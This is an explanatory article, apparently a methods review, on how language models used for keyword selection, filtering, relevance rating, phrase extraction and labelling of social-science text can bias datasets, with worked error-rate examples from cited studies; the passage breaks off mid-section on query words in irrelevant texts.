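# Language models as annotators and curators of research data: how their biases enter keywords, filters and labels

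## What language models do in a research data pipeline, and what counts as bias

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Models such as OpenAI's GPT or Meta's Llama can also follow written instructions, and in the past few years social scientists have begun using them instead of research assistants to find documents, discard irrelevant ones and sort the rest. Some of this work is annotation, or labelling, which means assigning each text a category or score, such as "hostile" or "left-wing", so that researchers can count it. The rest is curation, which means deciding which items enter the dataset.

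Much of the appeal of using language models as annotators is their low cost. *GPT as a Measurement Tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, 2026) estimates that scoring 240 State of the Union addresses on ten attributes costs about $2,600 with crowd workers and $3.46 with GPT-5. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reviewed 93 papers and found that a large fraction recommended models for annotation without rigorous validation, while only 8 argued against using them.

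In measurement, bias is an error that pushes a result in a consistent direction instead of averaging out over many items. Prejudice in the model, the everyday meaning of bias, can cause such an error, but so can a vague instruction or a badly chosen search term. Whether the error matters depends on the research question. A model that mistakes sarcasm for sincerity will have little effect on the results of a study of which topics people discuss, but will distort a study of how they insult each other a lot.

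### From a question to a dataset

Suppose a political scientist has an archive of millions of online posts and wants to know whether those about immigration became more hostile after an election, and whether supporters of the two main parties differ. A language model can help with most steps between the question and the answer.

| Step | What the model receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Choose search terms | The research question, perhaps with a few sample posts | A list of words and phrases |
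| Collect texts | Usually nothing; search software matches the terms against the archive | Nothing |
| Rate relevance | One post and a description of the topic | A score, for example from 0 to 100 |
| Filter | A post, or a batch of titles, and a condition for keeping it | Keep or discard |
| Extract phrases | A post and a description of what to look for | The matching passages |
| Label | A post or passage and the definitions of the categories | "Hostile" or "not hostile" |
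| Analyse | Usually nothing; statistical software compares the counts | Nothing |

The instructions and the item together form the prompt. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) recommends putting the task and the output format in a "system prompt", which stays the same throughout, and each text in a "user prompt". A script records each answer in a spreadsheet. The configuration consists of the model, its version, the prompt, the settings and the way the script reads the answers. Changing any of these can change the data.

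Each step works only on what the earlier steps let through. If a hostile post uses slang missing from the search terms, it never reaches the labelling step. A check of the labels will not reveal the loss, because it covers only posts already in the dataset.

The central document in labelling is the codebook, which contains the written definitions and rules for deciding which label a text should get. Fang and colleagues give an example from a study that scored students' goals for specificity. "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0. A plan to read "all the materials" for the Friday morning tutorial scores 1, and a plan to read all five articles assigned for it scores 2. Researchers then need a gold sample, a subset that people label carefully and use as the reference for judging the model. It should stay out of the prompt and any training data, and if the study will compare groups, it should contain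 enough texts from each.

The codebook and the prompt often develop together. *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (Törnberg, 2024) describes a loop in which people and the model code the same small set of texts, the researchers examine the disagreements and revise the instructions, and both code again. The researchers test the model on a separate validation set only when agreement is good enough.

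Some of these gold-standard samples are less reliable than the name suggests. Four expert annotators reached agreement above 0.85 on the student goals, but five people who rated the formality of the sentence "It happened to me but it settles down I promise" gave it scores from 0 to 83 on a 100-point scale. For a concept like formality, the reference is an average over people who disagree, and a model's "error" is its distance from that average.

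### GABRIEL, an example of current practice

In February 2026 OpenAI released GABRIEL, a free software toolkit that covers nearly all of these steps. OpenAI's announcement, *Scaling social science research*, presents it as a way for researchers with little technical background to turn text and images into numbers. GABRIEL sends standard prompts to GPT, many at a time, and collects the answers in a table. Its functions include filtering, removing duplicates, highlighting passages, classifying and rating. To rate a speech, the researcher supplies the text and a list of attributes, with or without definitions, and gets back a whole number from 0 to 100 for each attribute. A passage in which Barack Obama recalled the space race scored 90 for optimism about technology and 4 for populism.

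Asirvatham and colleagues, who built the toolkit, also used it to create a dataset on the history of technology. They started with the titles of all of the roughly 18 million articles in the English Wikipedia. A small, cheap model received 500 titles per request and a description of a "historically significant technology", and returned the titles that fitted. They ran this three times and kept any title the model had picked at least once, which left about a million. A stricter round, with 100 titles per request and a majority vote over eleven runs, left about 200,000. Merging duplicates halved that number, and classifying the remaining titles one at a time brought it to about 37,000. GPT-5 then supplied each technology's year of invention, year of wide adoption, country of origin and other details, largely from what it had learned in training. In small manual checks, the years were accurate.

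The researchers conclude from these data that the time from invention to wide adoption fell from about 50 years to about 5 over the industrial age. The example also shows how a curation rule can affect a finding. The analysis covers only technologies that date from 1800 to 2010 and have already reached wide adoption, so it can include an invention from 1850 that took forty years to catch on, but not one from 2005 that will take as long. The rule would therefore shorten the recent lags to some degree even if the true pace had never changed. The researchers' own definition causes this effect, not the model, but a model that applies a definition to 18 million titles also applies its side effects to all of them.

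Asirvatham and colleagues tested how accurately language models label text, using 1,141 yes-or-no tasks built from more than 300 public datasets with human labels. One such task is deciding whether a newspaper article is about sport. GPT-5 agreed with the human label on 85% of texts in the median task, and agreement in the middle half of tasks ranged from 71% to about 95%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, had a median of 64%. For 23 other attributes that several people had rated, GPT-5 tracked the human average better than a typical individual rater did on 13, about equally well on 7, and worse on 3.

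They also tested whether the model guesses an attribute from others that often accompany it. They generated 1,000 campaign speeches for British Labour Party politicians, with and without paragraphs on the environment. The speeches with those paragraphs averaged 94 out of 100 for being pro-environment, while the others averaged 2 despite being just as left-wing. This is good evidence that the model wasn't inferring environmental views from left-wing ones, at least on clean synthetic text.

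The tasks on which models do worst deserve as much attention as the median task. In the worst tenth of tasks, the leading models' accuracy was around 50% or lower, which is no better than chance on an evenly split yes-or-no question. A researcher with a new concept does not know in advance whether it will fall in that group. Asirvatham and colleagues, two of whom did the work at OpenAI, write in the paper that manual validation on a small sample is useful but "not necessary in many cases". In slides they presented in May 2026, they write that "Validation remains necessary", which fits their results better.

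### Why high accuracy can still give a wrong count

Accuracy counts two kinds of mistake together, such as missing a hostile post and calling a harmless post hostile. The true positive rate (TPR), called recall for a search or a filter, is the share of items truly in a class that the model puts in it. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of items outside the class that the model wrongly puts in it. Precision is the share of the items the model puts in the class that truly belong there.

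*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. In a test set of 164 pairs, the model identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs, a true positive rate (TPR) of 87.1%, and wrongly accepted 3 of the 94 others, a false positive rate (FPR) of 3.2%. Its precision was 95% (61 of 64), and few researchers would worry about a tool with these error rates.

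What they usually want, though, is the prevalence of a class, meaning its share of the whole collection. If the true prevalence is p, the model will report

measured prevalence = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

The first term counts the true members that the model finds, and the second counts the outsiders that it lets in. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the classical misclassification relationship. If 5% of pairs are truly similar, the measured share is 0.05 × 0.871 + 0.95 × 0.032, or about 7.4%. With the same two error rates, other true shares give these results:

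| True prevalence | Measured prevalence | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0% | 22% |
| 5% | 7.4% | 59% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 87% |
| 50% | 45.2% | 96% |

The same model overcounts rare things and undercounts common ones. In the top row, it labels about 97% of pairs correctly, but its count of similar pairs is still four times the true figure. This happens because it mislabels a small share of the many dissimilar pairs as similar, and these errors outnumber the similar pairs it finds. Much of what social scientists look for, such as threats or conspiracy theories, is rare. Precision falls from 95% in the test set, where 43% of pairs were similar, to 22% in a collection where 1% are, so precision measured on a balanced gold sample is a poor guide to precision in an archive where similar pairs are rare.

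*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a model that grades answers, wrongly accepting 30% of incorrect ones and rejecting 10% of correct ones. With this model as the grader, a collection with no correct answers would still score 30%.

### Random, constant and differential error

Most studies make comparisons, such as between two parties or between this year and last. The damage an error does to a comparison depends on its pattern as well as its size.

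Random error scatters labels around the right value without favouring a direction. Fang and colleagues simulated its effect on the link between the specificity of students' goals and their later performance. The true slope was 0.50, so each extra point of specificity went with half a point of performance. The estimated slope was 0.49 with error-free scores but fell to 0.29 when the specificity scores contained random noise. Noise in a predictor does harm by hiding real relationships, but it does not usually create false ones.

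Constant error moves every item by the same amount. Adding one point to every specificity score in the same simulation made the average wrong and gave some goals a 3 on a scale that ended at 2, but the slope stayed at 0.49. With yes-or-no labels, error rates that are the same in two groups can still shrink the difference between them. If the TPR is 87% and the FPR is 3% in both groups, true shares of 10% and 20% come out as 11.4% and 19.8%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8.4, but its direction stays the same.

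Differential error is error whose rate depends on who wrote the text, whom it is about, or another variable under study. In the example of posts about immigration, suppose that 10% of posts by each party's supporters are hostile. The model finds 87% of the hostile posts in both groups, but it wrongly flags 3% of harmless posts by supporters of party A and 10% of those by supporters of party B, perhaps because B supporters swear more. The measured shares are 11.4% for A and 17.7% for B. The study therefore reports a clear difference between the parties where none exists, even though the labels are about 93% accurate overall. If the true share among A supporters were 15%, the study would measure it as 15.6% and still report a higher share among B supporters, although the true share is higher among A supporters.

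Errors that average to zero across a dataset can still bias a comparison between groups. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives an example in which a model scores one group too high by δ/2 and an equally large group too low by δ/2. The mean error is zero, but the estimated difference between the groups is wrong by δ. A larger sample makes this estimate look more certain without correcting it.

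This is why differential error is the most dangerous of the three for comparisons, since it takes the same form as the finding the researcher is looking for. One overall accuracy figure cannot reveal it. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) argues that choosing a model implicitly means choosing an error profile. In its medical example, a model has to detect side effects equally reliably in treated and untreated patients. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found that models err in different directions, some towards leniency and some towards neutral labels, so a researcher who switches models halfway through a project may reverse a conclusion without changing the analysis. The triggers can be slight. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports shifts of 12 to 13 points from prestige cues alone.

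### Where the errors come from

Some of the bias comes from associations common in a model's training text, such as one between a dialect and aggression, which can carry over into labels. Törnberg notes that many models centre on English and the United States and can perform worse elsewhere, which would introduce differential error into comparisons between countries. There is less evidence for languages other than English, where this risk is greatest, since about 75% of the studies reviewed in *Large Language Model Hacking* looked only at English.

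Post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and avoid unwanted output, is another source of bias. A model with strict limits on controversial subjects may give poor answers about radical political messages, or none at all. A refusal is a case where the model or its provider's safety filter returns no usable answer. In a study of hostility, refusals are likely to affect the most hostile posts, which the study needs most.

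The remaining source is whatever the prompt leaves out. GABRIEL's standard rating prompt tells the model to follow the researcher's definition if there is one and "otherwise use your best consistent definition". Leaving the definition to the model often works well. Asirvatham and colleagues wrote 100 definitions of each of ten attributes, varying the wording but not the intended meaning. For nine attributes, the resulting ratings correlated at 0.8 or better with ratings made from the attribute's name alone. For the tenth, anger towards the other party, the correlation was 0.64.

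Problems arise when a researcher means something narrower by a term than the model's default reading. In another of their tests, posts praising animals and wildlife averaged 85 out of 100 for being "pro environment" when the prompt gave no definition, and 6 when it defined the term as support for clean energy. They take this as reassurance that the model follows a definition when given one, and I agree. But a researcher who had clean energy in mind and did not write it down would have filled the dataset with posts praising wildlife.

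## Keywords: choosing search terms and extracting phrases

Most studies of a large text archive begin with a keyword search. Recall matters more than precision at this step, because relevant texts missed by a narrow list of search terms are lost for good. A list that is too broad brings in irrelevant texts, which take time to process but do little lasting harm if they are discarded later. Recall is also harder to measure, because the researcher never sees the texts that the search missed.

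### How well people choose search terms

People are worse at choosing keywords than most of them expect. King, Lam and Roberts (2017), in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, described 10,000 Twitter posts to 43 people, mostly politics students at a selective American college. All the posts contained the word "healthcare" and came from the time of the Supreme Court's ruling on Obamacare, the US health insurance law. The participants had to list words that would select the posts about Obamacare and exclude the others, and they could look at a sample of posts as they worked.

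No two participants wrote the same list, and the median list had 8 words. Together they came up with 149 different words, 66% of which only one person listed. In a second task, on the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, the figure was 59%.

Almost all of the words were sensible, and the other participants would probably have accepted them on sight. People recognise a relevant word easily but have trouble recalling it. Psychologists have found that having several words from a set in mind makes the rest harder to retrieve, so the first few keywords a researcher writes down may block the next few.

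King and colleagues then ran each of the 43 Boston lists as a search and scored the mood of each post it returned, adding one point for each positive word and subtracting one for each negative word. On average, the posts were very negative for some lists, slightly negative for others, and fairly positive for a few, because those lists picked up messages of solidarity with the city. A researcher could have reported almost any mood, depending on which student had written the list.

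In their remedy, the computer finds candidate words and a person judges them. The researcher starts with a reference set of texts that are certainly on the topic, such as posts with one obvious hashtag, and a larger search set that may contain more. Classifiers, programs that learn to sort texts by their wording, learn to tell the two sets apart and then sort the search set. The useful texts are the ones they mistakenly assign to the reference set, because these are probably about the same topic in different words. The software ranks the words that best separate these texts from the rest, and the researcher picks the good ones and can repeat the process with the longer list.

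In a trial on the Boston posts, King and colleagues deleted the words "boston" and "#bostonbombings" from every post. The method still listed "prayforboston", "fbi" and "victim" as useful terms. But it listed "tsarnaev", the surname of the two bombers, as a term that points away from the topic, a mistake a person would notice at once.

### Search terms from language models

A language model has no such trouble with recall and can write 150 search terms in a few seconds. In *Generative AI Explorations*, the GDELT Project, which monitors news coverage around the world, asked two models from 2024, ChatGPT 4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for an exhaustive list of keywords for finding news about AI. ChatGPT returned 150 terms, but 145 of them were "AI" followed by something else, such as "AI and Blockchain". Plain "AI" was already on the list, so those 145 terms would not have found any extra articles.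 That left five working terms, and the list lacked "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), "superintelligence" and "algorithmic bias". Gemini's list had all three, along with the names of companies and products.

These were casual tests of old models, so they don't measure what current models can do. They still show that the length of a list is a poor guide to its coverage. A researcher can check for this quickly by counting, for each term, the texts that only that term finds.

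Studies of hostile language need search terms that include insults, which a language model may refuse to supply. *You get it through lexicography* (Abdelzaher and Tóth, 2025) found that newer GPT models refused direct requests for lists of offensive words that GPT-3.5 had often answered. Researchers can see a refusal, but they may not notice if a model instead offers a list of milder words. The search will then collect milder hostility, and the study will understate how hostile people are.

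### Tests against expert searches

The best measurements of model-written searches come from systematic reviews, which try to gather every study on a narrow question, usually a medical one. Specialist librarians can spend weeks on the search for one review. They write a Boolean query, which joins terms with AND, OR and NOT, as in "(rabies OR rabies virus) AND vaccine". Because the reviews list the relevant articles, researchers can run a model's query on the same database and count how many of those articles it finds.

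Wang, Scells and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews*, had ten models write search queries for about 70 medical topics, using five prompts. The librarians' queries had an average recall of 0.84. The best model, OpenAI's o1, had a recall of 0.43 to 0.65, depending on the prompt. The models' queries were usually more precise than the librarians', which returned about 50 articles for every relevant one. So the models tended to write narrow queries, which is the wrong compromise for a systematic review because it misses too many relevant studies.

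Results also varied between studies that used the same model. With the simplest prompt, one version of GPT-3.5 had a recall of 0.34 in this study and 0.08 in an earlier one by another team. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to broken queries. The earlier team ran whatever the model returned, including queries that retrieved nothing because of missing brackets and similar faults. Wang and colleagues used software to check each query and request a new one, up to 20 times, if it did not work. Much of the earlier study's low recall therefore came from punctuation errors rather than the model's choice of search terms.

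Other searches failed because several models, including GPT-4, required articles to mention "systematic review" or "meta-analysis". The searches were meant to find the original studies that a review would cover, and few of those use either phrase. On a second set of 40 topics, GPT-4's recall was at most 0.06 with all five prompts.

The model did much better when the prompt guided it through the task using a study already known to be relevant. With the most helpful starting study for each topic, its recall was 0.62, although a researcher would not know beforehand which study that was. Combining the queries from all the starting studies avoided this choice and raised recall to 0.70, close to the librarians' 0.72 on these topics. But only about one in 450 of the articles retrieved was relevant, compared with one in 29 for the librarians.

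Models do no better outside medicine when given only one simple prompt. *A Collection of Systematic Reviews in Computer Science* (Achkar, Gollub and Potthast, 2026) assembles 1,212 reviews with their original queries. Given each review's title and objective, GPT-4.1 mini wrote queries with an average recall of 0.10. The reviewers' own queries reached only 0.34, mainly because Achkar and colleagues had to simplify them to run on titles and abstracts alone.

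| Search | Reviews | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Librarians' queries | Medicine (Wang and colleagues) | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| o1, best prompt | Medicine | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| GPT-3.5, same prompt | Medicine | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Reviewers' queries, simplified | Computer science (Achkar and colleagues) | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, one prompt | Computer science | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Search by meaning, top 1,000 | Computer science | 0.70 | 0.06 |

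The method in the last row of the table uses no keywords. A small language model turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The search then returns the 1,000 texts closest to the review's title and objective. This found twice as many of the relevant articles as the simplified expert queries, but also returned many more irrelevant ones.

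There is also good evidence that models can write much better queries when they work in steps. In *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies*, Nasser, El-Hajj Fuleihan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini work in the same order as a librarian. The model first stated the review's objective and picked out the patients, the treatment, the comparison and the outcome. It turned these into a few main concepts, then listed synonyms, spelling variants and abbreviations for one concept at a time. The last step joined the synonyms with OR and the concepts with AND. Average recall over 81 medical reviews was 0.87, compared with 0.10 for GPT-4o with a direct prompt. Of the chained queries, 62 found every article the review had included.

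That is an impressive gain for a cheap model, but the test favored it in some ways. Nasser and colleagues did not report precision, and a query that returned half the database would also have high recall. They left out reviews whose searches returned more than 1,000 articles. They also took the objectives from the abstracts of finished reviews, whose authors already knew what they had found and what it was called. The results also depended heavily on the model writing its own description of the patients and treatments first. When it started from a ready-made description, average recall fell to 0.62 and 18 of the 81 queries found nothing relevant.

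Even so, the low scores of single-prompt queries seem to come more from how researchers prompted the models than from gaps in the models' vocabulary. A sensible procedure would be to ask the model for synonyms one concept at a time, add words from the archive using a method like that of King and colleagues, and have someone who knows the subject review the combined list, which is a task people do well.

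### How missing words change a result

Low recall can distort a finding because people's choice of words is related to their opinions. Supporters of same-sex marriage in the United States began to call it "marriage equality", so a search for "gay marriage" will miss a larger share of their posts than of their opponents' posts. If the search instead caught a random half of the relevant posts, the study would have less data but roughly the right answer.

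Di Bona, Fraxanet and colleagues (2024), in *Sampled Datasets Risk Substantial Bias in the Identification of Political Polarization*, used a complete record of one day on Twitter to test how well a keyword search captures political polarization. They studied Polish politics, which two parties dominated at the time, and placed each user on a left-right scale according to which politicians the user shared. They then compared the full data with the posts found by a broad list of general political terms, party names, well-known politicians and popular hashtags. The list matched about half of the 7,451 shared posts in the full political data. The two camps in this sample closely resembled those in the full data, although one was somewhat too small.

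Next they split the list by who used each word. The two camps used largely separate vocabularies, and a search with only one side's words made that side look far larger than it was. Di Bona and colleagues wrote these lists themselves, without a language model, but a model that mostly suggests one side's vocabulary would exaggerate that side's size in the same way.

Suppose groups A and B each wrote 5,000 posts about a policy, and 30% of A's posts and 50% of B's oppose it. The keywords suit A's way of talking, so they catch 80% of A's posts but only 40% of B's.

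| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant posts | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Of these, opposed | 1,500 (30%) | 2,500 (50%) | 4,000 (40%) |
| Posts the search finds | 4,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Of these, opposed | 1,200 (30%) | 1,000 (50%) | 2,200 (36.7%) |

Group A wrote half of the posts but makes up 67% of the sample, and opposition comes out at 36.7% when the true figure is 40%. For two groups of equal size, with recall r and a share p of opposed posts in each,

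measured opposition = (r_A × p_A + r_B × p_B) / (r_A + r_B).

The result is correct if the search has the same recall in both groups, or if the groups hold the same opinions. Otherwise it is biased towards the opinions of the group whose words are on the list. Better labelling would not remove this bias, since every post in the sample already has the right label.

The same effect can produce a false trend. Suppose the keywords caught 80% of both groups' posts last year, which gave the correct figure of 40% opposition. Then B's members adopted a new slogan, and recall for B's posts fell to 40%. Measured opposition would drop by more than three points, although nobody had changed their mind. Vocabulary can change quickly. During the Boston bombing, people who followed #BostonBombings missed much of the conversation when local users switched to #BostonStrong.

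If the researcher knows that the groups are the same size, weighting them equally gives the correct figure of 40%, the average of 30% and 50%. This works only if the search finds the same share of supportive and opposed posts within each group. If it instead finds 50% of the supportive posts in group B but 30% of the opposed ones, perhaps because opponents have their own name for the policy, it still catches 2,000 of B's posts, but only 750 of them are opposed. Measured opposition in B is then 37.5%. The overall figure falls to 32.5%, and equal weighting raises it only to about 34%.

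The choice of texts also affects the many studies that look for themes in a collection instead of counting opinions. Rangreji, Zhong and Field (2026), in *The Effect of Document Selection on Query-focused Text Analysis*, compared seven ways of choosing 1,000 texts from a collection of about 171,000. They made the comparison for 26 research questions about Covid-19 papers and patients' reviews of doctors, and ran four theme-finding programs on each selection.

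One question was how the pandemic had affected violence in society. The keyword search used the words of the question, and "society" matched the names of medical organisations such as surgical societies. About 300 of the 1,000 papers were grouped under themes related to such organisations, and only 5 of the 59 themes were relevant to the question. An embedding search found violence against health workers and young people's exposure to violence as separate themes, which the keyword search had missed. Another method, which added search terms automatically, found gun violence, although guns were not part of the question.

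Rangreji and colleagues recommend searching by meaning, with or without keywords, and advise against using keywords alone for open questions. The example supports this advice, but the averages are mixed. With one program, TopicGPT, the combined search gave more relevant themes than keywords on the Covid-19 papers (0.44 against 0.33 on their scale) and slightly less relevant ones on the doctors' reviews (0.32 against 0.34). They also scored relevance by comparing embeddings, which may favour searches that use embeddings. Searching with the raw words of a question is also a poor substitute for searching with a carefully chosen list of keywords.

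HiCode, another program they tested, includes the research question in its prompt. On the Covid-19 papers, its themes scored 0.65 for relevance even when the 1,000 papers were a random sample, and no selection method scored above 0.70. A language model given the research question will name themes that fit it, so relevant-looking themes in its summary of a collection don't show that the search found the right texts.

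### Extracting phrases from the texts

After collecting texts, a researcher may want to extract particular phrases from them, such as the complaints in a customer review or the policies mentioned in a speech. A language model can miss some of these phrases, as ordinary search software can, but only the model can also return a phrase that the text does not contain.

Felkner, Thompson and May (2024), in *GPT is Not an Annotator*, found both problems when they tried using GPT-3.5 Turbo to help build a test of prejudice in language models. Such a test consists of pairs of sentences, such as "All Jews are greedy" and "All Christians are greedy", and measures which one a model rates as more probable. A model that favours the stereotype in half of the pairs shows no bias. To make the sentences reflect prejudice people actually encounter, the team took them from open-ended surveys, an earlier one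 of LGBTQ+ people and a new one of 203 Jewish people. Normally, annotators with expert knowledge or experience of the community read the answers and write down each stereotype as a short phrase. The work is slow and often distressing, and the team hoped a model could take it over.

The team gave GPT-3.5 one survey answer at a time and told it to extract one stereotype it had not already listed. They ran this prompt once for each stereotype that human annotators had found in the answer. A researcher would not normally know how many there were, so the task was easier than it would be in practice. People then checked everything the model had extracted.

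| Group in the LGBTQ+ survey | Correct | Right meaning, needs grammar fixed | Opposite of the answer | Not in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 38% | 22% | 6% | 31% |
| Gay | 57% | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| Lesbian | 35% | 18% | 29% | 12% |
| Transgender | 35% | 23% | 6% | 32% |
| Bisexual | 31% | 21% | 2% | 43% |
| Nonbinary | 33% | 15% | 4% | 48% |

Over 30% of the extractions from the LGBTQ+ survey did not appear in the answers they supposedly came from. Extractions from the Jewish survey were somewhat better, with nearly 20% absent and 3% reversed, but fewer than half were correct as they stood. Some were too short to mean anything, such as "Jews control" for the claim that Jews control the US government.

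For LGBTQ+ respondents, the model repeatedly invented phrases such as "are confused" and "are promiscuous", and for Jewish respondents "are greedy" and "are manipulative". These are all real stereotypes, so they are hard to spot in a list, but the respondents had not mentioned them. The model was filling gaps with the prejudices most common in its training text. The prompt probably made this worse, because it required another stereotype each time and gave the model no way to report that it had found none.

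The reversals were more troubling, because many turned victims into offenders. Some lesbian respondents had written about men catcalling them, and the resulting test sentence was "Lesbians catcall others". An automatic comparison is likely to miss this kind of error, since the sentence shares most of its words with a correct one.

These errors differed between groups, so they would have affected any comparison of the groups. However, the figures for single groups are rough. The percentages for lesbians are all multiples of one seventeenth, which suggests they are based on only 17 extractions.

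Felkner and colleagues then built one version of each test from the human extractions and another from the model's, and ran 20 language models through both. If the two versions measured the same thing, models that scored as more prejudiced on one should also have done so on the other. R² measures this as the share of the variation in one set of scores explained by a linear relationship with the other. It was 0.73 for the Jewish survey, but 0.14 for the LGBTQ+ survey and zero for the sentences about lesbians. A developer who used the model-made LGBTQ+ test to choose the least biased system would have been choosing almost at random.

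This result is dated. GPT-3.5 was far behind GPT-5 in the labelling tests of Asirvatham and colleagues, and Felkner and colleagues say that another model or prompt might do better. The kind of task also matters. Achkar and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to extract facts such as the search query, the databases and the inclusion criteria from their computer science reviews. When they repeated the work by hand for a tenth of the reviews, the model's answer matched theirs in 85% of cases, and most of the differences were minor. Papers usually state such facts explicitly, while finding a stereotype in a survey answer often takes some interpretation.

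For the Finnish study *Applying computational approaches to energy discourse*, Kousa gave GPT-4 loose instructions in 2023 to list the keywords in social media comments and parliamentary speeches about electric car subsidies and sort them into topics. She compared the results with those of Etuma, a commercial program that uses dictionaries and fixed rules, and checked both against her own reading of 20 texts. GPT-4 had higher precision than Etuma (0.96 versus 0.70) but lower recall (about 0.6 versus above 0.8). It handled spelling mistakes better, but it tended to skip rhetorical phrases and subjects that a speaker mentioned only in passing.

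The comparison is small, and Kousa, who set the standard herself, used to work for Etuma's maker and sits on its board. Her figures are still useful because she reports them separately for the two kinds of text. GPT-4's recall was similar for the comments (0.61) and the speeches (0.58), so a comparison of how often citizens and politicians raise a subject would have been affected less than one would expect from the low recall. A study of their rhetoric would have been affected more, because rhetoric was among the things the model left out.

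The second study, *Out of Context!*, found that the order of the texts could change which keywords a model extracted. In 2024, Mervaala and Kousa gave ChatGPT-4o the same 20 tweets and 20 speeches four times, each time in a single conversation but in a different order. It extracted between 449 and 708 keywords per run, and more in the two runs that began with a tweet than in the two that began with a speech. Every text had been selected because it contained the phrase "green transition", but the model failed to list that phrase for 11 of the 40 texts in the run with the fewest keywords, and for one or two in each of the other runs.

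Starting a new conversation for each text removes the effect of order, but Mervaala and Kousa found that it also makes the categories less consistent. The model put "green transition" in the same category for every tweet within one conversation, but made up a dozen different category names when each tweet had its own. A codebook with a fixed list of categories would solve that problem, and the researcher could then send each text separately.

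Invented phrases are the easiest of these errors to prevent. If the prompt asks for exact quotations, ordinary software can reject any that do not appear in the source. Reversals can pass this check, because a few words quoted from a sentence about harassment may not show who harassed whom. To catch them, someone has to read the quotation in context. Omissions take even longer to find, because someone has to read whole texts without first seeing what the model extracted.

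## Relevance ratings: why models let too much in

A broad keyword search returns many texts that contain the right words but are about something else. Researchers often ask a language model to rate how relevant each text is, and discard those with low ratings. The prompt contains a query or a description of the topic, one text, and a scale. A common scale, borrowed from research on search engines, runs from 0 to 3. A text gets 0 if it has nothing to do with the query, 1 if it seems related but does not answer it, 2 if it gives a partial or unclear answer, and 3 if it is devoted to the query and contains the exact answer. Researchers usually keep texts rated 2 or higher.

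Some projects use more than one threshold. *Approaches in analyzing predictors of trial failure* (2026), a review of research on why clinical trials fail, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to sort abstracts into five levels of relevance. A reviewer then read the full abstracts at levels 4 and 5 but only the titles at levels 2 and 3. In validation, each screening step kept every relevant paper and let through about 16% of the irrelevant ones.

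A researcher can instead show the model two texts and ask which is more relevant. This helps to rank texts but does not show which ones are relevant, since one of two irrelevant texts will still be chosen. The number of pairs also grows quickly, reaching 499,500 for 1,000 texts. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (Farzi and Dietz, 2025) summarises earlier work in which comparisons matched human preferences best, but ratings of single texts were better for ranking search systems.

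### Overrating and confidence

Models tend to rate texts as more relevant than people do, an error called overrating. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured it in four small models that anyone can download. They used the 2019 and 2020 test collections from TREC, a research programme for comparing search engines. Each collection contains web queries and short passages that trained assessors rated from 0 to 3. The table gives the share of all passages that each model misjudged on the yes-or-no question of whether a passage was relevant.

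| Model | Overrated, 2019 | Overrated, 2020 | Underrated, 2019 | Underrated, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 38% | 45% | 4% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19% | 19% | 11% | 6% |
| Mistral-7B | 22% | 22% | 7% | 4% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 21% | 23% | 6% | 3% |

On the 0-to-3 scale, the models overrated 45% to 67% of passages, partly because a finer scale gives more ways to be wrong. Most of these errors were small. The models often gave an irrelevant passage a 1 or a 2, but rarely a 3. Counting only ratings of 2 and 3 as relevant produced less overrating than asking the yes/no question directly. A researcher who needs a yes/no decision may get better results by asking for a grade and choosing the threshold afterwards.

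Checking only the ratings a model was unsure of would miss most of the errors that Yu and colleagues found. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the label it chose. On the yes/no question, every model's average confidence was above 95% for both right and wrong answers. With graded ratings, Qwen's average on the 2020 collection was 97.7% when it correctly called a passage relevant and 97.4% when it wrongly did so.

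A model's stated confidence may still be informative. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, asked five models, including GPT-4o, to state their confidence from 0 to 100 with each rating. They repeated this with eleven versions of the prompt, ten of which gave the model a personality. Prompts for low agreeableness brought the ratings slightly closer to human ones, as one would expect if models are too generous by default. Chen and colleagues then trained a simple program on all eleven sets of ratings and confidence scores, using human labels for a tenth of the data. It predicted the remaining labels better than any single personality did. It did worse without the confidence scores, so they helped, but only after the program had learned from human labels how to use them.

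Comparing passages in pairs gives a better warning of errors. Yu and colleagues showed the model each pair in both orders and counted a tie whenever its choice changed. Between 24% and 45% of pairs were ties. Nearly a third were ties even when one passage was among the best for its query and the other was irrelevant. When the choice stayed the same, it was right 85% to 93% of the time. The model's confidence would not have revealed most of the ties, because in about three quarters of them it was more than 95% confident in both contradictory answers.

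### Query words in irrelevant texts

Models overrate some passages because they contain words from the query. Yu and colleagues took passages that both the assessors and the models had rated irrelevant, and added one sentence at the start. For the query "do goldfish grow", they tried three versions of this sentence. The first answered the question without using its words ("these orange cyprinids continue to increase in size"). The second mentioned "goldfish" and "grow" only as an example of words grouped together in a text. The third repeated the query.

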